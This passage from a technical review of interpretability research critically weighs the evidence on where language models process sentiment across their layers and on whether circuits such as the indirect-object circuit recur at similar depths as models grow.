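| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 |

These figures are for words split into two pieces. Words with more pieces take more layers, though in Llama 2-7B even six-piece words took only until layer 6. The second premise therefore holds, but "early" can mean the first tenth of one model and almost the first third of another. GPT-2, the subject of much of the sentiment research, is in the slower group.

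The mechanism that assembles split words in the first layers has limited bearing on sentiment, because common words such as "great" and "terrible" are usually single tokens. Combining whole words, as in "not great", is harder, and a control experiment suggests that the mechanism contributes much less to it. When Busigin and Pinter applied the layer 1 attention patch to ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. They did not test negation, which changes a phrase's meaning far more than an article does, so the first layers may contribute more to combining "not great" than "the cat".

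### Turning concepts into scores

The evidence for the third premise comes from Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They propose that models work in four overlapping stages:

| Stage | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combines nearby tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text from context |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidates for the next token |
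| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and adjusts the final probabilities |

The third stage was found by multiplying each MLP neuron's output weights by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Some neurons, called prediction neurons, strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, while others strongly lower the scores of a small set. In 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through the model. In the final layers, the neurons that lower scores outnumbered them. Consistent with this, the intermediate prediction read with the logit lens changed little in the first half of the model and then moved quickly towards the final prediction.

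Late layers turn features into next-token scores for every kind of prediction, whether the token is a verb ending or a judgment of a film. A late component that raises the score of "Positive" after the model has computed the sentiment is helping to produce the output, and it counts as sentiment processing only under a broad definition.

The four-stage account also fits poorly with the conclusion that sentiment processing sits at the input and output ends. Lad and colleagues place sentiment in the second stage, citing Tigges and colleagues, who found that interventions on sentiment work best there. The account is a hypothesis, and this part of it rests on earlier work, so it adds no independent evidence about sentiment. But it shows that one can accept the third premise and still expect the model to compute sentiment in its middle layers.

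One of their results could support the strong form, since it could mean that the middle layers do little. Deleting the first layer severely damaged the predictions, but deleting a single middle layer, or swapping it with its neighbour, did little damage. Overall, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy after these interventions. However, the researchers removed only one layer at a time, so other layers may have done the same work or compensated for the loss. They also averaged the results across a million tokens of general text, most of which have little to do with sentiment. The logit lens detects only progress towards the next token, so it would miss a layer that works out the sentiment of a phrase for later use.

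### Peaks at both ends of GPT-2

Hatua patched GPT-2's 12 layers one at a time to test directly where the model processes sentiment. Hatua measured sentiment using a linear probe on the final layer, with 95% accuracy on held-out texts, so the results describe how each patch changed the probe's prediction, not the model's own answer.

The first experiments swapped positive words for negative ones. Patching at the changed word had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3, peaking at layer 0. The effects in these layers also varied little with the surrounding text, with an average variability of 0.038, compared with 0.356 in the later layers. Hatua concludes that the early layers detect a word's sentiment regardless of context.

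The second set had 8,000 sentence pairs covering phenomena such as negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and film genre ("haunting" is praise for a horror film but not for a romantic comedy). The effects peaked at layer 11 for eight phenomena, including simple negation and sarcasm, and at layers 0 to 2 for the others. None peaked in layers 4 to 7, although Hatua had expected peaks in the middle layers.

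Hatua lists 14 phenomena when describing the data but refers to 15 in the results, probably because one of them appears in both the late group and the early group. That one is the contrast between conditional and actual statements ("would have been outstanding if not for" and "was outstanding despite"). The shares Hatua gives for the two groups, 57% and 43%, match eight and six out of 14.

A second inconsistency is that Hatua reports layers 9, 10 and 11 as the three most important for 13 of the 15 phenomena, although several of these must also have peaked in layers 0 to 2. Both can be true only if "peak" and "most important" refer to different measures, and the paper does not explain the difference.

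The main difficulty is that patching could have produced much of this pattern in any model. As in the 12-layer patching example, patching the residual stream has less effect with depth at the changed word and more effect with depth at the final position. Hatua's word-level effects also shrink with depth, while the total importance of the layers for the contextual pairs rises at every step, from 829 at layer 0 to 5,537 at layer 11. The probe takes its input from the final layer, so a patch there replaces the representation being classified.

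Whether this explains the late peaks depends on details of the patching, mainly which positions it covered, and Hatua gives these details only for the word-level tests. Patching the whole stream at every position would have had the same effect at every layer, but the effect varied between layers. Patching the outputs of single components would not necessarily have produced a peak. Many of the pairs, such as "nice" and "not nice", also differ in length, and it is unclear how Hatua matched their positions.

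Some of Hatua's "contextual" pairs are plain word swaps, such as "incredible" for "abysmal". If the peaks reflected how GPT-2 works, these pairs should have peaked early, like the word swaps in the first experiments, but they peaked at layer 11. The same kind of change peaked early in one test and late in the other, which suggests that the set-up caused the difference.

The middle layers also account for more than an equal share of the total importance. Layers 4 to 7 account for 39%, compared with 46% for layers 8 to 11 and 15% for layers 0 to 3. An equal division among these three groups of four layers would give each 33%. No phenomenon peaked in the middle layers, but a layer can contribute to every phenomenon without being the most important for any of them.

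### Good news and bad news at different depths

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) used patching to test whether instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B process positive and negative sentiment in different layers. Each test compared a neutral message with a positive version and a negative version. For example, the neutral message "I just received an email about my PhD program today" was compared with one version in which the sender had got into the programme and another in which the sender had not.

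The measure was a valence score for the model's next token:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \log p_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \log p_j.$$

$P$ is a set of words such as "congratulations" and "thrilled", and $N$ contains "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". For each of 100 prompts per condition, Venkatesh patched the residual stream from the emotional message into the neutral one and recorded the layer where the patch had the largest effect. The effect peaked 14% to 27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53% to 66% of the way through for good news. The difference was highly significant in all three models.

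The models do respond to the difference between good and bad news. In 69%, 80% and 85% of cases, the good version raised the score and the bad version lowered it. Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but if each score moved up or down independently at random, both conditions would be met only 25% of the time, so the result is stronger than the paper suggests. Because it concerns only the models' output, it doesn't show at what depth they process sentiment.

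The peaks are much harder to interpret, first because of the word "maximum". A patch from bad news should lower the score, so its effect should be negative. Suppose patching the final position at five successive depths changes the score by 0, 0, +1, +3 and +4 for good news, and by 0, 0, −1, −3 and −4 for bad news. This model treats the two alike, but the highest value comes at the last depth for good news and at the first two for bad news, where the patch does nothing. Taking the maximum of a signed number would therefore create a late peak for good news and an early one for bad news.

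Venkatesh does not say whether the maximum is of absolute values, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The paper calls the peak effect a "magnitude", and prompts with a larger peak effect tended to have a more negative score (correlations of −0.49 to −0.68), which fits an absolute value better. But the plots of single prompts use a signed scale, on which negative effects look as dark as small ones, and Venkatesh describes the bad-news plots as most active in the lowest layers.

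The choice of positions matters just as much. The method replaces "the corrupted residual stream" at a layer without specifying positions, while the plots come from patching one position at a time. If the main results come from patching all positions at once, every layer should have nearly the same effect, and rounding errors or the padding of shorter prompts could determine which layer has the largest. If they come from patching only the final position, absolute effects should be largest in the late layers for both kinds of news.

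The peaks would be most informative if Venkatesh had patched each position separately and compared absolute values, but even then they might reflect the wording. A single word such as "rejected" can convey most of a piece of bad news, so patching that one position early would be enough. Good news spread over several words would have its largest effect only after the model had combined the information at one position. Venkatesh similarly suggests that words such as "rejected" and "failed" are easier to detect from the surface of the text. The texts in a pair also do not always share a topic. In one example, the bad news is about regained weight and the neutral baseline is about a hike.

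A steering experiment gives further reason to doubt the early peak. Venkatesh took the average difference between emotional and neutral messages at the last token, at each condition's typical peak layer, and added it to 50 neutral prompts. The good-news direction raised the score for 92% to 100% of the prompts. The bad-news direction had the opposite of the expected effect in Llama and a weak effect in the Qwen models, as one would expect if the early layer does not yet represent the bad news at the last token.

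Even at face value, these results do not favour the strong form of the claim that sentiment processing sits at the input and output ends of the network. Good news peaks slightly past the middle, and nothing peaks in the last third.

### Concepts that stay readable at every depth

Nalagatla and colleagues also applied their sign method to every layer of the same four models. They ran each token through the model by itself, preceded only by a start-of-text marker. The average score per concept was between 0.848 and 0.915 at every layer, compared with about 0.65 for random sets of tokens. At each layer, 98% to 100% of the concepts passed the threshold. In randomly weighted versions of three of the models, between 0 and 11 concepts passed, so the structure comes from training.

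The residual stream would produce a flat curve like this if the embedding supplied the concept and later layers left it in place, so the curve is little help in locating where the model processes the concept. It also doesn't measure the effects of negation or any other context, because each token was presented alone.

A second measure, the number of token clusters, does vary with depth. The researchers started from a fixed set of tokens instead of labelled concepts. For each token, they collected the tokens with the most similar signs, sorted them into clusters, and kept the clusters that shared more signs than expected by chance. The number of clusters was high near the embedding, lowest between 22% and 33% of the way through the model, and higher again in later layers.

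This dip comes at about a quarter of the depth, and the number recovers well before the output, so it doesn't clearly support a quiet middle. The labelled concepts were also as easy to detect there as elsewhere, and all of them passed the threshold in all four models. Tokens may share fewer signs with their neighbours in these layers for reasons unrelated to how much processing the layers do.

The researchers describe a concept as present early and its answer as readable late, which resembles the boundary claim. Part of the evidence is a patching test on factual prompts, in which they corrupted the subject of a sentence and then restored the correct signs at that token in a single early layer. This recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability. Restoring the complete vector at the embedding would recover the lost probability in any model, so the result supports the idea that signs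 carry the content but does not show where the processing happens.

They also followed one prompt, "the capital of France is", through the layers. At the last token, the closest matches were "capital", "city" and "currency" by 12% of the depth, and candidates such as London, Madrid and Paris by 38%. Paris became dominant only near 75%. This is a single factual example, but in it the model narrows down the answer in layers that, under the strong form of the claim, only pass information along.

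### Emotion in the middle layers

Interventions in the middle layers can change how a model judges sentiment. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) derived directions for eight emotions from labelled Reddit comments and tested how these affected sentiment classification in two Qwen2.5 models. They intervened at layer 14 of the 0.5-billion-parameter model and layer 18 of the 3-billion-parameter model, both roughly halfway through.

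Removing the subspace that these directions span lowered accuracy on tweets from 87.2% to 77.8% in the smaller model and from 87.5% to 77.8% in the larger one. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension cost less than one point. The comparison is unfair, however, because the emotion subspace contains a much larger share of the vector, so removing it does more general damage. Khan and colleagues therefore also removed only a fraction $\beta$ of it:

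$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^\top h.$$

The columns of $Q$ span the emotion subspace, and the researchers chose $\beta$ for each text so that the change matched the size of the one from removing a random subspace. On tweets, removing the emotion subspace then lowered performance by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random ones, a real but small effect. On film reviews, the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests, so the effect there is uncertain.

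Sofroniew and colleagues found larger effects on a different behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding a "blissful" direction in the middle layers while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding a "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

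Neither set of interventions refutes the strong form, because both could change a model's answer even if the middle layers only passed along what earlier layers had written. Khan and colleagues also tested only one layer per model, chosen by a procedure that excluded the first and last, so their results cannot be used to compare the middle with the ends.

Better evidence comes from texts in which the emotion depends on context. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a cheerful message from someone who had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol (paracetamol) and wanted more. The texts differ only in one digit, which has no sentiment of its own. The early layers showed no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the direction for "terrified" became much stronger for the dangerous dose, especially at the token just before the model's reply. Neither the embedding nor the assembly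 of words can produce this difference, because the model must first connect the dose with the drug and the danger.

Another pair of prompts described a marriage in which things had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, followed by identical sentences about an anniversary party. In the early layers, the two prompts differed mainly at the word "hard" or "good". In the late layers, the difference persisted through the shared sentences, so these layers represented the party differently depending on what had come before.

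The depth at which negation is represented can also depend on the token position. When a user wrote about feeling or not feeling an emotion, early layers already distinguished the two cases at the last word of the statement, but only later layers did so at the token just before the reply.

These results measure directions in the model's activations and do not identify the components responsible. They still count against the fourth premise, because the model's representation of the text's emotional meaning changes after the early layers have processed the words.

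### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the boundary claim, that some sentiment processing happens at a model's input and output ends, is correct. The embedding separates many positive words from negative ones, and the nine-head circuit that Tigges and colleagues found in GPT-2 small includes a head in the last layer.

Sentiment processing does not sit only at the input and output ends, even if the ends are defined generously as the first and last thirds of the network. In GPT-2 small, the middle third is layers 4 to 7, which contain three of the nine heads in the sentiment circuit. These three write the review's sentiment at the word "movie". In Pythia-2.8B, almost all the heads that Tigges and colleagues identified are in the middle third. If only the first and last layers count as ends, eight of the nine heads in GPT-2 small fall in between.

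Even if these heads only carry sentiment from one token to another, as a defender of the strong form could argue, GPT-2 small also reverses sentiment at negated words. Changing a judgement from negative to positive is processing by any definition, and two of the candidate neurons for this reversal are in layers 5 and 6.

The evidence on individual components comes from small models, and nobody has traced a sentiment circuit head by head in a model the size of Claude. The results for Claude support the same conclusion, but they do not rule out that a large model does more of its sentiment processing near the output than GPT-2 does.

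## What counts as the same circuit in a larger model

In GPT-2 small, head 7.5 carries sentiment from the words of a review to a later token. Because head numbers are arbitrary, head 7.5 in GPT-2 medium may have nothing to do with sentiment. The two models also share no weights, and their residual streams differ in size. Anyone who claims that a larger model keeps a circuit therefore has to define what counts as the same circuit.

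Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, compares matching circuits across models to a problem in neuroscience. No two brains are identical, so researchers match cells in different brains by their function, their connections or the genes they express. Language models need similar criteria, and a circuit can meet one but not another. According to *What, Where, and How* (2026), most research on shared mechanisms is framed as a single yes-or-no question, although parts of that question can have different answers.

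### Four standards of sameness

| Standard | What has to match | What it would mean for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Both models have components that do the same job | Each model has a head that copies sentiment from an adjective to a later token |
| Algorithm | The components carry out the same steps in the same order | In each model, one head writes a summary at "movie" and a later head reads it there |
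| Internal representation | A simple map converts one model's vectors into the other's | The small model's sentiment direction, once converted, also works in the large model |
| Relative depth | Corresponding components lie at the same fraction of the network's depth | The heads that read the summary lie two thirds of the way through each model |

Trott argues that two circuits must at least perform the same function to count as the same. The case is more convincing if they also match in position, connections to other components or the stage of training at which they appear, but none of these is essential.

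Trott's own experiment found heads with matching functions in different layers. It tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random starting weights. At every size, these heads tended to appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, even though all nine runs used the same architecture and training data. The match in function is provisional because Trott measured where the heads attend, not how removing them affects the output.

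Representations can also match at different depths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps of the form

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b$$

between the residual streams of a smaller model $A$ and a larger model $B$ from the same family. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and looked for the layer of the larger one whose vectors correlated with it best. The best match for the halfway point of Pythia-70M was only a third of the way through Pythia-160M.

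The maps preserve much of what the smaller model represents. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-2 small up to its middle, converted the vectors, and ran the rest of GPT-2 medium on them. The prediction loss was 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. Individual features tied to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, so a map that works for other concepts may not work for sentiment.

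Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used similar maps to steer a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with vectors from a 2-billion-parameter one. On most tasks, the converted vectors had much the same effect as vectors fitted directly to the larger model. The researchers chose layers at similar relative depth before fitting the maps, so this result does not test whether relative depth stays the same.

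*VERS* (2026) extends the approach to models with up to 235 billion parameters. A direction that shortens reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B did the same, once mapped, in every Qwen3 model in the study. But the researchers tuned the steering strength for each model, and tools built to read the small model's internal states worked only partly on the larger ones.

Such maps relate what two models store, but give little evidence of how the models compute it. Two models could have equivalent sentiment directions even if quite different attention heads write to them.

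### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence about circuits in larger models comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the name-choosing task from the patching experiments, in which the model should complete "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave a ticket to" with "Anna". Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for the task in GPT-2 small, with three main steps:

1. At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier "Tom", and induction heads attend to the token that followed it.
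2. Inhibition heads carry this signal to the last token, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and raise its score.

The model needs no knowledge about Anna or Tom. It only has to find the name that occurs once and copy it.

### Reuse across tasks in one model

Researchers use "reuse" to mean both that one model uses a circuit for several tasks and that a larger model has the same circuit as a smaller one. These claims need different evidence. A researcher can compare the lists of heads that one model uses for two tasks, because head 15.14 is the same head in both, but comparing lists this way is meaningless between models of different sizes.

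*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. In Colored Objects, the prompt gives one worked example, then lists objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

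In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word, uses it to select a candidate and copies that candidate with mover heads. In IOI, inhibition heads select the candidate by directing the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects three other heads direct them towards the right colour.

Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. For a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, only 17% of the circuit's components also belonged to the IOI circuit and 22% to the Colored Objects circuit. For naming capital cities, the overlap was 25%.

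GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours on offer. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%. It rose to 93.7% when they also did this to a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

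The model did not solve the task unaided, because the researchers supplied the answer by choosing which colours to suppress. The more informative result is that the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works on inputs very unlike those of IOI.

Merullo and colleagues also found the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small in GPT-2 medium, with one change. The negative mover heads in the small model lower the score of the correct name, whereas the one in the medium model lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps the model choose correctly. They then compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in IOI with the top ten in Colored Objects. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the leading IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also behaved as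 mover heads in Colored Objects, so the same functions can recur across tasks even when the most important heads differ.

Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ, since Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found structurally different circuits in Pythia that performed the same computation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) considers Merullo and colleagues' results alongside a study in which the IOI circuit gained extra connections when the prompt changed. It concludes that circuits can be reused, but that researchers should presume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

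### The same steps from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues asked whether circuits stay the same during training and across model sizes. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models suit the question because they share training data and their developers published 154 snapshots from each model's training. The last column of the table gives the correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLP blocks in the circuit.

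| Task | Example | Expected continuation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave a ticket to" | "Anna" | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 0.90 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | A plural verb, such as "are" | 0.72 |

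The researchers ranked every connection with a form of edge attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation to path patching, then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that met their 80% performance threshold.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues interpret the growth in circuit size as the same roles spreading across more heads. Only the greater-than correlation is significant at the 5% level, because Pythia has six sizes in this range and a correlation across six points must exceed about 0.81. Larger models also have more components to begin with, which could explain some of the growth.

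Even within one model, a circuit can keep working while individual heads change roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main successor head, a head that raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 acquired more of it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall.

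To test whether the algorithm stayed the same, the researchers worked out the IOI circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M. It has the three steps described above, plus copy-suppression heads that lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, they divided the effect of the expected types of head by the effect of all heads that could influence that step. If the name-mover and copy-suppression heads changed the logit difference by 3, and all heads together changed it by 4, the ratio would be 75%.

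The scores stayed fairly level after the circuit formed and were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. They exceeded 70% for the heads that produce the answer and were generally above 50% for the other steps. Pythia-70M never learned the task, and the researchers left out the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters because of the compute they required.

This is good evidence that the main steps recur, but a score of 50% means that heads of unknown type account for half of the effect, and these could differ from model to model. The researchers report that Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads and relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name, while the larger models use both. The test covered only IOI. For the other three tasks, the researchers compared performance and circuit size but did not follow each step of the algorithm across models.

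Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested Pythia and GPT-2 models on IOI without matching individual heads. They made variants of each model by altering components outside its IOI circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they measured whether a model's internal vectors were closer, allowing for a linear map, to those of its own variant or to those of another model. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score is

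$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2p - 1|.$$

Congruity is 1 if the other model is closer as often as the variant is, and 0 if the variant is always closer. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on this task, and that interpreting the smaller one is therefore enough.

That can be true only at a coarse level, because only one of the two models uses duplicate-token heads. The low score between families is also hard to interpret. Models from different families may represent text differently for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, whereas a variant that differs from the original only outside the circuit is likely to resemble it closely.

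### Numerical comparison within and across families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with "Yes" or "No", and each was right at least 98% of the time. The researchers swapped the two numbers to corrupt the prompts and patched each attention head at the last token.

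They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to check whether the "Yes" and "No" prompts already formed separate groups at the input of the layer containing the most important head. The effects in the table are shares of the full difference between clean and corrupted prompts.

| Model | Top head | Relative depth | Effect of top head | Effect of next head | Groups already separate? |
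|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Yes |

In the Qwen models, the groups separated only after the top head's layer, and Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads there create the "greater than" signal. In Llama and Gemma, the groups began to separate by layers 13 and 18 respectively, so the top head seems to amplify a signal that earlier components produce. Gemma's top head is at almost the same relative depth as the Qwen models' top heads but appears to have a different function.

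The Qwen models resemble each other most clearly in what their top heads do. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 feeds heads 24.5 and 24.7, which act on two different neurons, one that raises the score of "Yes" and one that raises the score of "No". Qwen3-1.7B has a similar branching structure. The strongest links into the main heads had effects of 0.15 and 0.25 in these two models. The evidence for a shared algorithm is weaker in Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, where no link the researchers list had an effect above 0.07.

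The contrast between families also has a weak point. Bhardia and colleagues write that no small set of heads stands out in Llama or Gemma, but Llama's top head has about 2.6 times the effect of the next one, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. The evidence for a difference between Llama and Qwen therefore comes mainly from PCA, and the researchers examined only the two directions of greatest variation. A linear probe might find the answer along another direction in earlier layers of Qwen too.

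*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) also reports that models of about 1 billion parameters with different architectures use different circuits for tasks that combine several operations. If this is also true of the largest models, researchers would have to analyse each model family separately, although broader regularities might still hold across families.

### What the Pythia result would assume about sentiment

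None of these circuit comparisons tested sentiment. The Pythia result can extend to sentiment only if the smaller model can do the task. All the Pythia models except the smallest ended up about equally good at the four tasks, but in the sentiment study by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could complete the toy stories. Smaller models therefore have no working circuit for those stories that could also appear in a larger one.

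It also assumes that models have few ways to solve the task. IOI has a simple solution, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Negation and sarcasm could well be such tasks. When they tested the algorithm, they classified only attention heads, but the neurons that respond to negated words in GPT-2 small are in MLP blocks. And if a model has several overlapping sentiment circuits, a larger model could keep all of them but rely on a different one.

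The sentiment circuits found so far can't be compared directly across model sizes. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues traced circuits for film reviews in GPT-2 small and for stories in Pythia-2.8B, so both the task and the model changed. Nguyen and colleagues used the same rewriting task in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B and found similar competing mechanisms, but these models come from three families.

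The experiment on commas and full stops comes closest to testing whether a circuit stays the same within a model family. It used the same stories in two sizes each of Pythia, Gemma and Qwen. In every pair, the larger model also stored sentiment at punctuation, but patching the punctuation had a larger effect than in the smaller model for Pythia and Gemma, and a smaller effect for Qwen. The experiment patched whole groups of positions, so it cannot show whether the same kinds of heads write and read the stored sentiment, or at what depth they do so.

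## Whether circuits change depth as models grow

Even if a larger model keeps a smaller one's circuit, researchers still need to know which layers to search. The parameter count is a poor guide, because a model with more parameters doesn't always have more layers. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, but Pythia-1B has 16. Similarly, Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Researchers therefore have to start from the number of layers when they predict where a circuit will be.

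### Three rules for a circuit's layer

Suppose that a head is in layer $l$ of a model with $N$ layers, counting from 0, and that a model with $N'$ layers has a head with the same function in layer $l'$. Three simple rules could connect the two:

$$\text{input rule: } l' = l, \qquad \text{output rule: } l' = l + (N' - N), \qquad \text{fraction rule: } l' = l\,\frac{N'-1}{N-1}.$$

The input rule keeps the head's distance from the embedding, the output rule keeps its distance from the unembedding, and the fraction rule keeps its relative depth. Dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$ puts the first layer at 0 and the last at 1. For a head in layer 8 of a 12-layer model, the rules predict these layers:

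| Rule | 12 layers | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Output | 8 | 20 | 44 |
| Fraction | 8 | 17 | 34 |

Each rule suits a different kind of work. Combining the tokens of a split word takes a few layers, which fits the input rule. Turning finished features into next-token scores fits the output rule. The fraction rule would hold if a deeper model did the same work in smaller steps.

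Under the strong form of the boundary claim, one half of the sentiment circuit would follow the input rule and the other half the output rule. The first would stay within a few layers of the input and the second within a few layers of the output, so every added layer would widen the gap between them.

A head in layer 0 stays in layer 0 under both the input rule and the fraction rule, and a head in the last layer stays in the last layer under both the output rule and the fraction rule. All three rules make different predictions only for circuits between the first and last layers.

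### The most important head in Pythia and Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh looked for the head that matters most for the name-choosing task in three sizes of two model families. Venkatesh ablated each head in turn and recorded how much the logit difference between the two names fell. The table compares the results with what each rule predicts from the next smaller model.

| Step | Input rule | Output rule | Fraction rule | Observed |
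|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M to 1.4B (12 to 24 layers) | 8 | 20 | 17 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B to 6.9B (24 to 32 layers) | 12 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B to 1.5B (24 to 28 layers) | 23 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B to 7B (28 layers in both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Pythia, the top head's relative depth falls from 0.73 to 0.52 at the first increase in model size and stays there at the second. The fraction rule is therefore off by five layers for the first increase and exact for the second. None of the rules predicts the jump in Qwen2.5. The last row can't be used to test them because its two models have the same number of layers.

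The top head alone is also an unreliable summary of a circuit. Venkatesh lists the five highest-scoring heads in each model. In Pythia, their average relative depth goes from 0.55 to 0.52 to 0.74 as the models grow, even though the top head is earlier in the largest model than in the smallest. The ranking measures damage, not function, so the top head could detect the repeated name in one model and copy the answer in another. A change in its depth would then not show whether either step had moved.

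The choice of test questions can affect the top head's location more than the choice of model does. Venkatesh also tested factual recall, with prompts such as "The capital of France is", on two sets of facts. One set contained all the facts that a given model knew, and the other only the 84 that all three Pythia models knew. In Pythia-6.9B, the top head was in layer 4 for the first set and layer 16 for the second. In Pythia-1.4B, it was in layer 12 for the first and layer 23 for the second. Changing the questions moved the top head by 11 or 12 layers within a single model, whereas each step up in size moved it by four on the name-choosing task.

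### What ablating layer 0 damages

The jump to layer 0 in Qwen2.5 would be an exception to all three rules if the name-choosing circuit were really there. Alternatively, ablating a head in layer 0 may damage the model's performance on any task.

Part of the difficulty comes from grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. A position's key affects how much attention it receives, and its value is what a head copies from it. All the Qwen2.5 models use this design, while each head in Pythia has its own keys and values. Ablating a shared value in Qwen2.5 disables every head in the group. That is seven heads in the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, and six in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where they make up half of the layer's attention.

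This also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in one or two heads. On the name-choosing task, one ablation did at least 80% of the possible damage in every Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models needed two to five. But that one Qwen2.5 ablation covered six or seven individual heads. The contrast between the families is larger for factual recall, where the Pythia models mostly needed dozens of ablations. Even there, Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, so the attention design may not be the cause.

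Two results suggest that ablation in layer 0 does general damage. Head 0.6 of Qwen2.5-1.5B ranks first both for choosing names and for recalling facts, and in the 7-billion-parameter model the top heads for the two tasks belong to the same group. In both models, ablation in layer 0 also removed more than 90% of the accuracy on facts. The paper attributes this loss to a single group of heads in one passage and to all the layer's heads in another. Lad and colleagues also found that deleting the first layer severely damaged predictions on ordinary text.

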